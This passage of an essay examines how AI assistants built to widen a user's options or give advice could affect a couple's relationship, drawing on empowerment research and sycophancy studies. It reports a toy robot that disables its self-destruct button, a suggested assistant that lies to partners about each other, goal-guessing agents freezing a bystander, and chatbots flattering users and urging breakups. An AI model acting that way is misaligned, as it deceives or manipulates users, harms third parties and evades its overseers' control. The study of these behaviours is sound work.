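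Mobility also isn't obviously a loss. *Not too far to help*, a study of residential mobility and donations, used data from a national panel and found that people who moved more gave more to distant beneficiaries. The proposed reason is that they think of themselves as citizens of the world. If so, mobility weakens the favouritism at issue in Scheffler's second objection.

Local groups may suffer, though. Oishi and other colleagues reported in 2007 that in cities where people seldom moved, attendance at baseball games depended less on whether the home team was winning. Hirschman would have called those spectators loyal. In an experiment by the same researchers, people who stayed with one team through a series of tasks helped a struggling member more than people who changed teams between tasks. The participants had only just met, so even brief stability seems to matter.

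People seem to mind losing their friends. Oishi, Kesebir and colleagues (2013), in *Residential mobility increases motivation to expand social network*, randomly assigned some people to think about living a mobile life. These people used more words about loneliness and sadness than people who thought about a stable life, and expected to have fewer friends in future. Thinking about mobility also made them keener to widen their circle.

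Others may rely more on the person who moves with them. A British Psychological Society digest describes research in Turkey that found romantic partners were more central to the lives of people who had moved often. Such people may live far from their families and have more casual friendships. The research is correlational, but if it applies to Ana, moving could make Ben matter more to her partly because he is the only person she knows in town.

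### Confiding in friends who could leave

The research on relational mobility is more encouraging. Its standard questionnaire has twelve statements about the people around the respondent, including "If they did not like their current groups, they would leave for better ones" (quoted in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*).

Schug, Yuki and Maddux (2010), in *Relational Mobility Explains Between- and Within-Culture Differences in Self-Disclosure to Close Friends*, used relational mobility to explain why Americans tend to tell their close friends more about themselves than Japanese people do. Telling a friend a secret shows that you trust her, because she could use it against you. The risk is worth taking if she might otherwise drift away. If she will be your friend for life whatever you do, you have less to gain, and if she repeats the secret, you may have trouble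 finding another friend.

The researchers surveyed 74 students in northern Japan and 93 in the American Midwest. The students rated how likely they were to tell their closest friend and their closest relative about things such as their biggest secret and greatest failure.

| Average rating | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Relational mobility of the people around them (1 to 6) | 3.79 | 4.41 |
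| Likelihood of confiding in closest friend (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.15 |
| Likelihood of confiding in closest relative (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.61 |

In both countries, students who thought the people around them could easily change relationships confided more in their friend (correlations of 0.29 in Japan and 0.27 in the United States). They didn't reliably confide more in their relative. The theory predicts this difference, because people can't stop being relatives the way they can stop being friends. After Schug and colleagues accounted for relational mobility, the remaining difference between the countries in confiding in friends was small enough to be due to chance.

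A second study of 94 Japanese students found a similar correlation (0.23). Students who had made more new acquaintances recently also confided more in their closest friend, and the students' belief that confiding strengthens relationships largely accounted for both results. *Associations Between Individual‐ and Group‐Level Relational Mobility and Big Five Personality* cites a later comparison within Canada, in which European Canadians reported more relational mobility than Asian Canadians and confided more in close friends.

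These correlations are modest. The Americans also confided more in their relatives, and that gap is slightly larger than the gap for friends. Relational mobility can't easily explain the gap for relatives, because within each country it didn't predict confiding in them. Whatever does explain it may also explain the gap for friends, which the theory attributes to relational mobility.

*Relational mobility predicts social behaviors in 39 countries* (Thomson, Yuki and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 16,939 people in 39 societies. Relational mobility was highest in Mexico and Puerto Rico and lowest in Japan and Malaysia. Where it was higher, people reported confiding more in their closest friend or partner, being more intimate with them, and being more willing to help a close friend in a crisis. Relational mobility accounted for up to 54% of the differences between societies in confiding and intimacy,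 and for 23% of the differences in willingness to help.

Thomson and colleagues explain the effort using the example of a friend in the navy. Telling him your secrets won't keep him here if the navy may send him to another city at any moment, but it might if he is free to decide for himself. When they replaced relational mobility with how often people moved house and how many new acquaintances they had made, the results were less consistent. So the studies of movers and the studies of relational mobility conflict less than they seem to, because many people who move house have little choice about which friends they leave behind.

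### Fewer friends kept, and more effort for each

The two patterns can also occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a close friendship is worth 10 to a person and that the effort of keeping it up, by confiding and helping, subtracts 1. In a village where hardly anyone can change friends, a friend will stay with probability 95% without the effort and 97% with it. The effort gains the villager only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so it isn't worth making. In a city where friends have plenty of other company, the probabilities are 50% and 80%. There the effort gains 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it is worth making. The city resident works harder at the friendship than the villager does, yet has a 20% chance of losing it, compared with the villager's 5%.

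An acquaintance might be worth only 2 to you. In the city, trying to keep her gains you 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which doesn't make up for the effort, so you don't try, and you lose half of such acquaintances. A researcher will therefore conclude that easy leaving makes people devoted if she asks about your closest friend, and careless if she asks how readily you let people go.

The 39 societies show some signs of this. In those with more relational mobility, more people thought divorce was justifiable (a correlation of 0.51) and people had had more romantic partners. There was some evidence that they also tried more often to lure away other people's partners. People in these same societies also said they confided more in the partner or friend they had.

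This effort helps make the other person stay, unlike the investments Ana and Ben stopped making in the earlier example once they were less likely to stay together. Easy leaving should therefore discourage Ben from building a darkroom in a house Ana may never live in, but encourage him to ask how her day went. Some investments lose value if a couple separates but also make the couple more likely to stay together, which is why Stevenson allowed that easier divorce could lead some couples to invest more. The investment model would also predict that the effort makes people more committed.

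People in mobile societies may also be closer to their friends without working harder, because they can choose friends who suit them. Thomson and colleagues found that friends and partners were more alike where relational mobility was higher. People confide more easily in somebody who shares their opinions and has made the same mistakes.

None of this helps people nobody is eager to keep. A tedious old man in a village still gets invited to things because everyone has always invited him, but in a city he is invited only if someone thinks he is worth the trouble. Similarly, members of a choir may work hard to keep their two best friends there and do nothing to keep the other thirty people.

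*Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* supports this worry with the negative result stated in its title. It also cites a meta-analysis in which people in more mobile societies contributed no more than others in games where cooperating cost them money. Such games resemble raising money for a church hall roof more than listening to a friend. In some theoretical models, too much choice of partners harms cooperation because people depend less on their current partners and cheats can always find new victims.

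### Comparing societies

Thomson and colleagues say that their results are correlational, and that trust in strangers could just as easily make a society more mobile as result from mobility. Both could also have a common cause. They found less relational mobility in societies with a history of growing rice, which requires neighbours to coordinate their labour and irrigation. People who have to share water with the same families for generations may learn to keep embarrassing failures to themselves, and their descendants may do the same even if they can easily change friends. The researchers adjusted for current wealth and geographical region, and their data fitted their own account better than some rival ones, but that doesn't settle whether mobility or trust came first.

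The samples were also unusual. Thomson and colleagues recruited people through Facebook advertisements that offered feedback about their friendship or romance, and 86% of the final sample were women. Women and men gave similar answers, but people who want feedback about their relationships may already work harder at them than others do. Participants also reported their own confiding and helping, and people in some countries may be more willing than people in others to describe themselves as open and generous.

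Relational mobility is measured through people's perceptions, and *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, a within-country study, notes that nobody had yet attempted an objective measure. The questionnaire also combines two things that matter separately to Ana: chances to meet new people, which provide substitutes, and freedom to choose and leave relationships, which provides a way out. Answers about the two were strongly related (0.65) but didn't behave like a single quality. Because the main results use a combined score, they can't show whether people confide more when their friends are free to leave or when their friends have somebody else to go to.

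National averages are also a poor guide to individuals. The 54% refers to differences between societies, and the correlations among Schug and colleagues' students were much weaker. In a mobile society, everyone can leave, so everyone has a reason to make an effort. If Ana alone became freer to leave, the theory implies that her friends would try harder to keep her, but that she would have no new reason to try harder to keep them, because they would be no more likely to leave.

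## What would an assistant that measures options do to a relationship?

An assistant that keeps Ana's options open has to tell whether she has more of them this month than last. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, and the choice of measure would affect how the assistant treats Ben. None of their papers tested a close relationship, so any conclusion about one extrapolates from their definitions.

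### Counting what a person can bring about

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani treat a person's actions as messages sent along a channel, and what she later perceives as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information her actions could carry about what follows:

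empowerment = the largest possible value of I(action; later state)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which here is the average number of bits that someone who saw only the outcome would learn about what she did.

Suppose Ana is at a station with four trains, each going to a different town. Anyone who saw where she arrived could tell which train she took, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. If two of the trains go to the same town, there are three results and she has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a signalling fault sends every train to a random town, she has 0 bits, although she could still end up in any of the four.

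Ana's choice of train would carry the full 2 bits only if she took each one equally often. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes this pattern of behaviour as a way to score a situation, not a prediction. Ana might take the train to Ben's town every time and still have 2 bits of empowerment, but she would drop to 1 bit if two of the other trains stopped running. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would therefore work to keep the other trains running, even if she never took them.

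Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment makes no reference to goals and takes no account of human error. Their own measure, goal-attainment power, starts from a list of conditions a person might want the world to be in, such as "Ana lives with Ben". For each one, the assistant estimates C, the chance that she would attain it if she tried. It multiplies C by a number slightly below 1 for every step she has to wait, and a goal she has already attained counts as 1. Her power is then:

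power = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ), where ζ is greater than 1

The exponent ζ makes reliable goals count for more. When ζ = 2, the assistant adds up the squared probabilities of the outcomes a person can choose to pursue. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a 0.5 chance of getting whichever outcome they pursue and scores log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would score 1 bit.

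Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural value because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of eight outcomes has 3 bits, but if chance picks one of the eight whatever she does, she has minus 3 bits.

### A life with Ben or a life with Carl

Suppose Ana has a 0.9 chance of a life with Ben if she tries for one, and a 0.1 chance of a life with Carl, whom she met once at a wedding. The squares of these chances add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Then Ben takes a job abroad, Carl calls, and the two chances swap. The squares still add up to 0.82, so by this measure Ana has lost nothing.

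This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call Neutrality, which makes a person's power depend only on how the chances are distributed, not on which goal has which chance. The axiom would also affect what their assistant does, because the probability that it takes an action depends only on how much long-term power it expects the action to lead to. If one action would lead to a 0.9 chance of Ben, another to a 0.9 chance of Carl, and everything else were equal, the assistant would be equally likely to take either.

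The trading-up argument also made Ben exchangeable, but only if Carl was at least as funny and patient as Ben. Under this measure, Carl only has to be as attainable, and a 0.9 chance of living alone on a canal boat could replace a 0.9 chance of Ben without changing Ana's score. The measure also has a version of trading up, because another axiom requires power to rise whenever any goal becomes more attainable. Ana would therefore score slightly higher with a 0.91 chance of Carl than with a 0.9 chance of Ben.

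Heitzig and Potham could reply that they were defining power, not love, and that Neutrality is a reasonable claim about power. A woman who could marry either of two men isn't less free because she prefers one of them. An assistant that gave Ben more weight than Carl would also need some estimate of what Ana wants. Heitzig and Potham were trying to avoid that, although they mention a version of the assistant that would gradually form such an estimate.

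This defends the measure, but not an assistant that relies on it alone. A passport office can treat all destinations alike because it doesn't plan anyone's journey. Ana also can't fix the problem simply by choosing Ben. C is her chance of success if she tries, so if it has fallen to 0.1, she will probably lose him however much she wants him.

### Which goals are on the list

Suppose eight men, including Ben, would certainly marry Ana if she asked. If the eight marriages are the only goals on the list, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits while she is undecided. Once she marries Ben, only one goal is left, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An assistant using this list would count the wedding as a loss of all 3 bits.

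But a marriage also makes other goals possible. Suppose the designer adds nine goals that Ana could share with Ben, such as raising a child or running a bakery, and each has a 0.9 chance once they are married. Each contributes 0.81, and the marriage itself, which she has attained, contributes 1. Ana now has log₂ (1 + 9 × 0.81), or about 3.05 bits, slightly more than before the wedding.

That lead depends on very small decisions by the designer. If the designer leaves the marriage off the list and includes only the nine shared goals, married Ana has 2.87 bits, fewer than she had while undecided. Heitzig and Potham also require every situation a person could be in to satisfy at least one possible goal. If the designer adds remaining single to the list to meet this requirement, undecided Ana has log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and is ahead again.

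A larger problem is that the comparison treats the nine shared goals as out of reach until the wedding, although the formula already counts them while Ana is undecided. If she wanted a child with Ben, she could marry him first, so that goal counts with a small reduction for the delay. The table ignores that reduction.

| Goals the designer counts | Ana undecided | Ana married to Ben |
|---|---|---|
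| The eight marriages | 3.00 bits | 0 bits |
| The marriages, and nine goals with Ben only after the wedding | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| The same, and remaining single | 3.17 | 3.05 |
| The marriages, and nine goals with Ben before and after the wedding | 3.93 | 3.05 |
| The marriages, and nine goals with each man before and after the wedding | 6.05 | 3.05 |

In the last row, marrying loses Ana 3 bits, as it did in the first. Adding the good things about marriage to the list doesn't change this if she could have them with any of the eight men, because she can still reach all of them until she chooses. So the measure can reward a decision only when she would lose something by waiting.

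Waiting often does reduce what Ana can have with Ben, since he may hold back while she hesitates. Suppose each goal she could share with him falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and only the goals with Ben count. If Ana stays undecided, she then has log₂ (8 + 9 × 0.25), or 3.36 bits, still more than the 3.05 she would get by marrying him now. Her total falls below 3.05, to 3.04, only if two of the other men have also married someone else. An assistant using this measure would see a reason for her to decide, but rather late.

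Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, because some goals come in more versions than others and someone could manipulate the list. If the designer splits "a life with Ben" into four entries, one for each town where he and Ana might live, Ben counts four times as much. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the list with every possible state of the world, each treated as a goal. But the score would then depend on how finely the assistant's model divides up Ana's life. A model that distinguishes forty jobs but records only whether she is single or in a relationship would give Ben hardly any weight.

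The exponent can benefit Ben. Suppose Ana divides her attention between Ben and Marco and has a 0.5 chance of a life with either if she tries for it. The squares of these chances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If she devotes herself to Ben instead, so that her chance with him rises to 0.9 and her chance with Marco falls to 0.1, the squares add up to 0.82. With these numbers, an assistant would have a reason to help her secure one bond and let the other go. This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call Reliability Preference.

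So an assistant of this kind need not always prefer more men to fewer. But its preference for a secure bond is limited, since four men at 0.5 each would give 1.00, which beats 0.82. And by Neutrality, a secure bond with Marco and a remote chance of Ben would score exactly as well as a secure bond with Ben and a remote chance of Marco.

### Menus and second thoughts

An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer Ana as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham show that theirs would stop at some point, because people with too many options make mistakes. In their model, one person chooses from a menu on which every option leads for certain to a different result, and those results are her only possible goals. She is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular one of the others, so a higher β means better judgement. The best number of options is about:

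(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2 and β = 2, this comes to about six. She would pick the option she wants 60% of the time from a menu of six, compared with 88% from a menu of two. Yet she scores higher with six options, at 1.09 bits rather than 0.63. That trade-off may be good for choosing a sandwich, but it is poor for choosing a husband, since she would end up with the wrong man two times in five. The formula also leaves out satisfaction, and the students were less satisfied after choosing from 24 dating profiles than after choosing from six.

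Mistakes also explain why the robot in Heitzig and Potham's example asks for one confirmation from someone who gets one in ten instructions or confirmations wrong. If she fails to confirm, she and the robot start again. With a small penalty for delay, her chance of getting what she wants is 0.89 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking more often eventually lowers this chance because she may fail to confirm a correct instruction. This robot considers only her power at that moment. In an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham found that a more patient robot asks more often.

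Ana would be glad if her assistant asked her to confirm once before it sent her resignation to the wrong address. But the model assumes that her errors are independent slips and that being asked doesn't change what she wants, and doubts about a marriage seldom fit those assumptions. If her assistant asks her every week whether she is sure about Ben, she may start to wonder what it has noticed. The model also leaves out the effect Gilbert and Ebert found in photography students, who liked a print less when they could still exchange it.

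*Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to addressing this. It proposes that the less certain an assistant is of a person's preferences, the more strongly it should preserve her options. It adds that those options depend partly on what she believes and wants, so the assistant also has to consider how its behaviour will change her. By that standard, an assistant that kept Ana undecided for three years couldn't claim to have left everything as it was, because she might no longer be able to care about Ben as she once did.

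Heitzig and Potham also have a result about an assistant's binding commitments. They consider a perfectly rational person who isn't sure what the robot will do. If the robot can bind itself in advance to what it would have done anyway, it never does worse and usually does better, because the person can plan around the commitment. Ben would benefit in the same way from a promise by Ana. But the proof covers only the assistant's own commitments, so it doesn't imply that the assistant should help Ana bind herself, and Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate how people affect one another's power.

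Heitzig and Potham suggest, without a formal analysis, that the robot might mislead people about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to attain. If Ana and Ben are each looking for alternatives only because the other might be, an assistant could improve both their chances by convincing each that the other has stopped, whether or not it's true. Heitzig and Potham mention a penalty for such lies as a possible remedy.

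If the couple found out, they might want to get rid of the assistant. In another of Heitzig and Potham's toy models, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables its self-destruct button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive the person of its help.

### What happens to the person next to the user

So far Ben has appeared mainly as one of Ana's goals. The early simulations had nobody in his position. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a small grid with a robot, one simulated person and no one else the robot could harm. A locked door stood between the person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way.

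Yang and colleagues included a bystander in the simulation mentioned earlier. They generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained one assistant to widen the user's options and another to guess the user's goal. They measured the bystander's loss of influence against an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant widened options | Bystander lost influence: assistant guessed the goal |
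|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% of layouts |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are clear. In this test, widening the user's options was less harmful to the person next to her than trying to give her what she wanted. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The option-widening assistant already expected the bystander to move at random and had less reason to freeze it. So an assistant that knew Ana wanted a quiet life with Ben would not automatically be kinder to Ben.

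When assistants did harm the bystander, they did so in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the run. Another narrowed a passage and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved a box to free it because doing so wouldn't have helped the user.

Ana's assistant could harm Ben in similar ways. It might fill her Saturdays with interviews until there was no day left for the two of them to view a house. Or it might do nothing about an unanswered email in which Ben asks whether to pay the deposit, since her options stay the same whether or not he loses the money. This kind of neglect would be hard to spot, because each decision looks as if the assistant is just staying out of the couple's private matters.

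The percentages in the table show the share of layouts in which the bystander was harmed, not how severe the harm was. The simulation also measured influence only three steps ahead, and the bystander never learned from what happened or objected to it. Ben would do both, and he might speak to Ana or stop looking at houses.

To reduce the harm to the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the influence of both the user and the bystander, giving them equal weight. They tested it in 110 layouts, in 106 of which the ordinary option-widening assistant had harmed the bystander. The joint version increased the bystander's influence in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. Users reached their own goals less often as a result.

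Giving Ben's influence over Ana as much weight as her own options would be a strange rule for a couple. Ben most wants to influence whether Ana stays, and she is entitled to decide that herself. An assistant that followed this rule would have some reason to make her easier to persuade, which would be dangerous if she needed to get away from him.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would also consider Ben, since it combines the power of everyone affected and gives most weight to whoever has least. In the simplest setting of their formula, if Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, no gain to Ana would make up for Ben losing his, which would protect him from being left with no choices. But Neutrality applies to Ben as well. If he loses his chance of a life with Ana and gains an equal chance of a life with somebody else, his score stays the same, so the assistant would not count the change as a harm.

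### Finishing the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues did test an assistant on people, though only on programmers. To train it, they cut a program off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how predictable the rest was. They took the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and then stop. The idea is that a person has little empowerment while she types something anyone could have predicted. If the assistant types it for her, she gets to the next decision sooner.

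The training data came from 4,138 competitive-programming questions, each with another language model's attempted solution. Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on simulated programmers, and one assistant more than doubled the success rate of its strongest rival.

In the study with 18 people, each participant worked on one of two Python problems for 15 minutes with each assistant. Most preferred the assistant that made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and whose suggestions were about half as long. They may have preferred it largely because it interrupted them less. Interrupting less would be worth copying in an assistant that gives advice about love, but the study provides no evidence on what that advice should be.

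Effective empowerment, the measure Ellis and colleagues use, could cause trouble if someone applied it to Ana's private life. It depends on how she actually behaves, whereas the original measure of empowerment is how much information her actions could carry. Suppose she could spend each evening with Ben or with Marco. If she always goes home to Ben, an observer learns nothing new from her choice, so her effective empowerment is 0 bits. If she chose by tossing a coin, it would be 1 bit. The original measure would be 1 bit in both cases. An assistant that tried to raise her effective empowerment over such choices would therefore score better if she became less faithful. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant doesn't do this because it only finishes predictable text, but anyone who adapts the idea to relationships would have to guard against it.

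Even finishing predictable text is riskier outside programming. Ellis and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for other kinds of writing, and for assistants that act automatically when they can predict what a person will do. If Ana has sent Ben nearly the same message every night for six years, it is as predictable as a closing bracket, and an assistant trained this way would offer to send it for her. A programmer doesn't care who typed the bracket, but Ben would probably care who wrote the message, because he values that Ana thought of him before she went to sleep.

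## How do today's AI assistants affect users' relationships?

Developers don't usually train assistants to widen people's options. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the common method. A language model first learns from a large collection of text. Developers then gather people's judgements of its answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores to adjust the language model. Many also add training examples generated from a written description of how the assistant should behave. None of these steps measures how many futures a user can still reach, the quantity that Heitzig and Potham's assistant would try to increase.

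Studies of today's assistants therefore can't show what Ana's assistant would do to her relationship with Ben, but they are relevant to two related ways an assistant could harm it. The assistant might give advice that weakens the relationship, for instance by agreeing too readily that Ben is selfish. Or it might become a substitute for Ben. It is available at any hour and doesn't get bored, so Ana might tell it about her day and have nothing left to tell him.

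### Advice that hears one side

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine programming help, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

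The models looked for conversations that could leave a user believing something false, that let Claude judge what was right or good for the user, or that handed Claude actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as breaking up with someone. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential". They ask whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgements and actions are true to her values, whereas engineers measure empowerment by how much she could bring about. In one of the paper's examples, someone who values lasting friendships keeps investing in them, but the friends move away or have other priorities. Sharma and colleagues don't count this person as disempowered. They also wouldn't count Ana as disempowered if she knowingly drifted away from Ben, whatever the effect on him.

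Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which involved false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But when Sharma and colleagues also counted moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. No other subject had a higher rate, and the rate for software development was below 1%.

In some of the severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave or block them. Some users ended relationships because of this advice. Others had Claude write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and decide how many hours to wait before replying, over 50 or 100 exchanges. In about 50 conversations, users reported sending partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and Sharma and colleagues give "It wasn't me" as one typical phrase.

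All this evidence comes from transcripts. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a couple made up the following week. Like Claude, they had only the user's account of the partner. Some of the users who left may have been right to leave.

Users seem to like conversations that have the potential to disempower them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but it was still above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't found out.

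Those ratings matter because developers may train on them. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers the model ranked highest didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged the problem nor corrected it.

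Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks at sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people too much. It covers about 38,000 conversations, drawn from a million in March and April 2026, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships.

Anthropic's explanation is that people push back more often in conversations about relationships (21%, compared with 15% elsewhere), and that Claude is more sycophantic when they do. For example, Ana might complain that Ben missed her concert, and the assistant might suggest that he was stuck at work. She replies that he always does this and lists four other occasions. The assistant has never heard from Ben, so it has no evidence to offer in his defence and ends up agreeing with her.

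Anthropic also found that Claude helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to. This could lead Ana to believe she has an alternative to Ben when she doesn't. If Marco writes that it would be nice to catch up, and her assistant agrees that he obviously still has feelings for her, she will start comparing Ben with Marco, even though Marco only wanted to hear how she was.

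Anthropic then created training examples based on the ways people argue back. It tested the new models by giving them the opening of real conversations in which older versions had already flattered the user, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as the version before it. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product with another Claude model as the judge, and it says too much changed between versions to attribute the whole improvement to the new examples. The test also measured only what Claude wrote, not what people did afterwards.

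### Flattery and making up

Experiments can show more about cause. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues began with 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in an average of 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

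Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to do something about the quarrel, such as apologizing or changing their behavior. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got disapproving ones.

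| Quarrel | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined, with the reply labelled human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Their own, in a live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

Neither the tone of the reply nor the label made a clear difference to these effects. People trusted advice less when they thought a machine had written it, but the advice influenced them just as much.

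The live chat is the most informative because the quarrels were real, and it produced the smallest effect, about half a point on the scale. Even there, Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they were willing to do, not whether anyone apologized or was forgiven. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't show how much of the effect came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them humble. Cheng and colleagues had looked at neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement.

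A person who is less willing to apologize isn't always worse off. A woman whose husband shouts at her whenever dinner is late may already apologize too often, and an assistant that agreed with her might help her. In the imagined quarrels, though, most readers thought the person had behaved badly, and flattery does the most harm in such cases.

The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or how things might look to them, which suggests that an assistant could help people make up by raising the other person's perspective. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Writing a letter for an experiment is closer to reconciling than giving a rating on a scale, but it doesn't show that the two people would reconcile.

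A study without any AI in it provides better evidence for the idea. In "A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time" (2013), Eli Finkel and colleagues followed 120 married couples for two years. On average, the couples grew less happy with their marriages in the first year. In the second year, half of them wrote about a recent quarrel three times, for seven minutes each, from the perspective of a neutral person who wanted the best for both spouses. Their marriages stopped getting worse, while the other couples' marriages kept declining. Finkel and colleagues asked both spouses about a marriage that continued after the experiment, which researchers studying chatbots have not done.

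An assistant could easily ask Ana how a mutual friend would describe the missed concert. Ana should probably write the apology herself, though. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude wrote for them, and Ana may have to apologize again if Ben learns that she didn't write the first apology.

People are unlikely to choose the more useful assistant for themselves. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the assistant that gave them. This is consistent with the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' sample.

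### What the companies say they want

According to OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), when someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help her weigh the pros and cons.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rules for how its models should behave, includes a similar case in which a user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend. In the approved reply, the assistant tells her that only she can decide and asks what was happening when her feelings began to change. In the rejected reply, it tells her that merely asking the question means the relationship is over and that she should move on to "bigger and better things". The assistant would be advising her to leave her boyfriend for someone better, even though it has no information about him or any alternative partner.

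In another example, a user wants to stop talking to all his friends because they never understand him. Here the approved reply discourages him. It warns that he might end up feeling more alone, and suggests telling his friends how he feels or talking to someone else he trusts. The rejected reply invites him to rely on the assistant instead. Both examples fall under a general rule that the assistant may not form any relationship with a user that undermines the user's ability or wish to have relationships with people.

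OpenAI clearly wants its users to have people in their lives, but it is more cautious about whether they should keep a particular person. I think this caution is roughly right for an assistant that has heard only one side of the story, and it suits Ana better than a verdict. But it may be less neutral than it looks. Cheng and colleagues found that readers take a neutral reply as agreement. If that is right, a woman who mentions a passing doubt and gets a sympathetic question about when her feelings changed may conclude that they have changed. A more balanced assistant might also ask what she would miss.

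Asking a question is also a poor way to respond to someone whose boyfriend has hit her. Sharma and colleagues otherwise want assistants to leave decisions to the user, but they think immediate safety should come first for people in acute crisis.

Anthropic similarly doesn't want Claude to give confident verdicts on a one-sided account, such as agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. Both companies are describing what they intend, and a model's behaviour can fall short of that. Anthropic found that a quarter of relationship conversations were sycophantic.

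OpenAI says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it does look at whether they come back every day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Cheng and colleagues' results make return visits hard to interpret, because people may come back because the advice helped them or because the assistant told them they were right.

OpenAI has continued to revise these rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified which kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. Companies have given less attention to the person the user is talking about, and their documents mention people like Ben only as partners whom users like Ana might leave.

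### Company that is always available

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, as they might a friend or a lover. Ana can't marry one or have it collect her from hospital, so it isn't quite the substitute for Ben that Marco is. But it could replace Ben in one role at a time, starting with listening to her complain about work.

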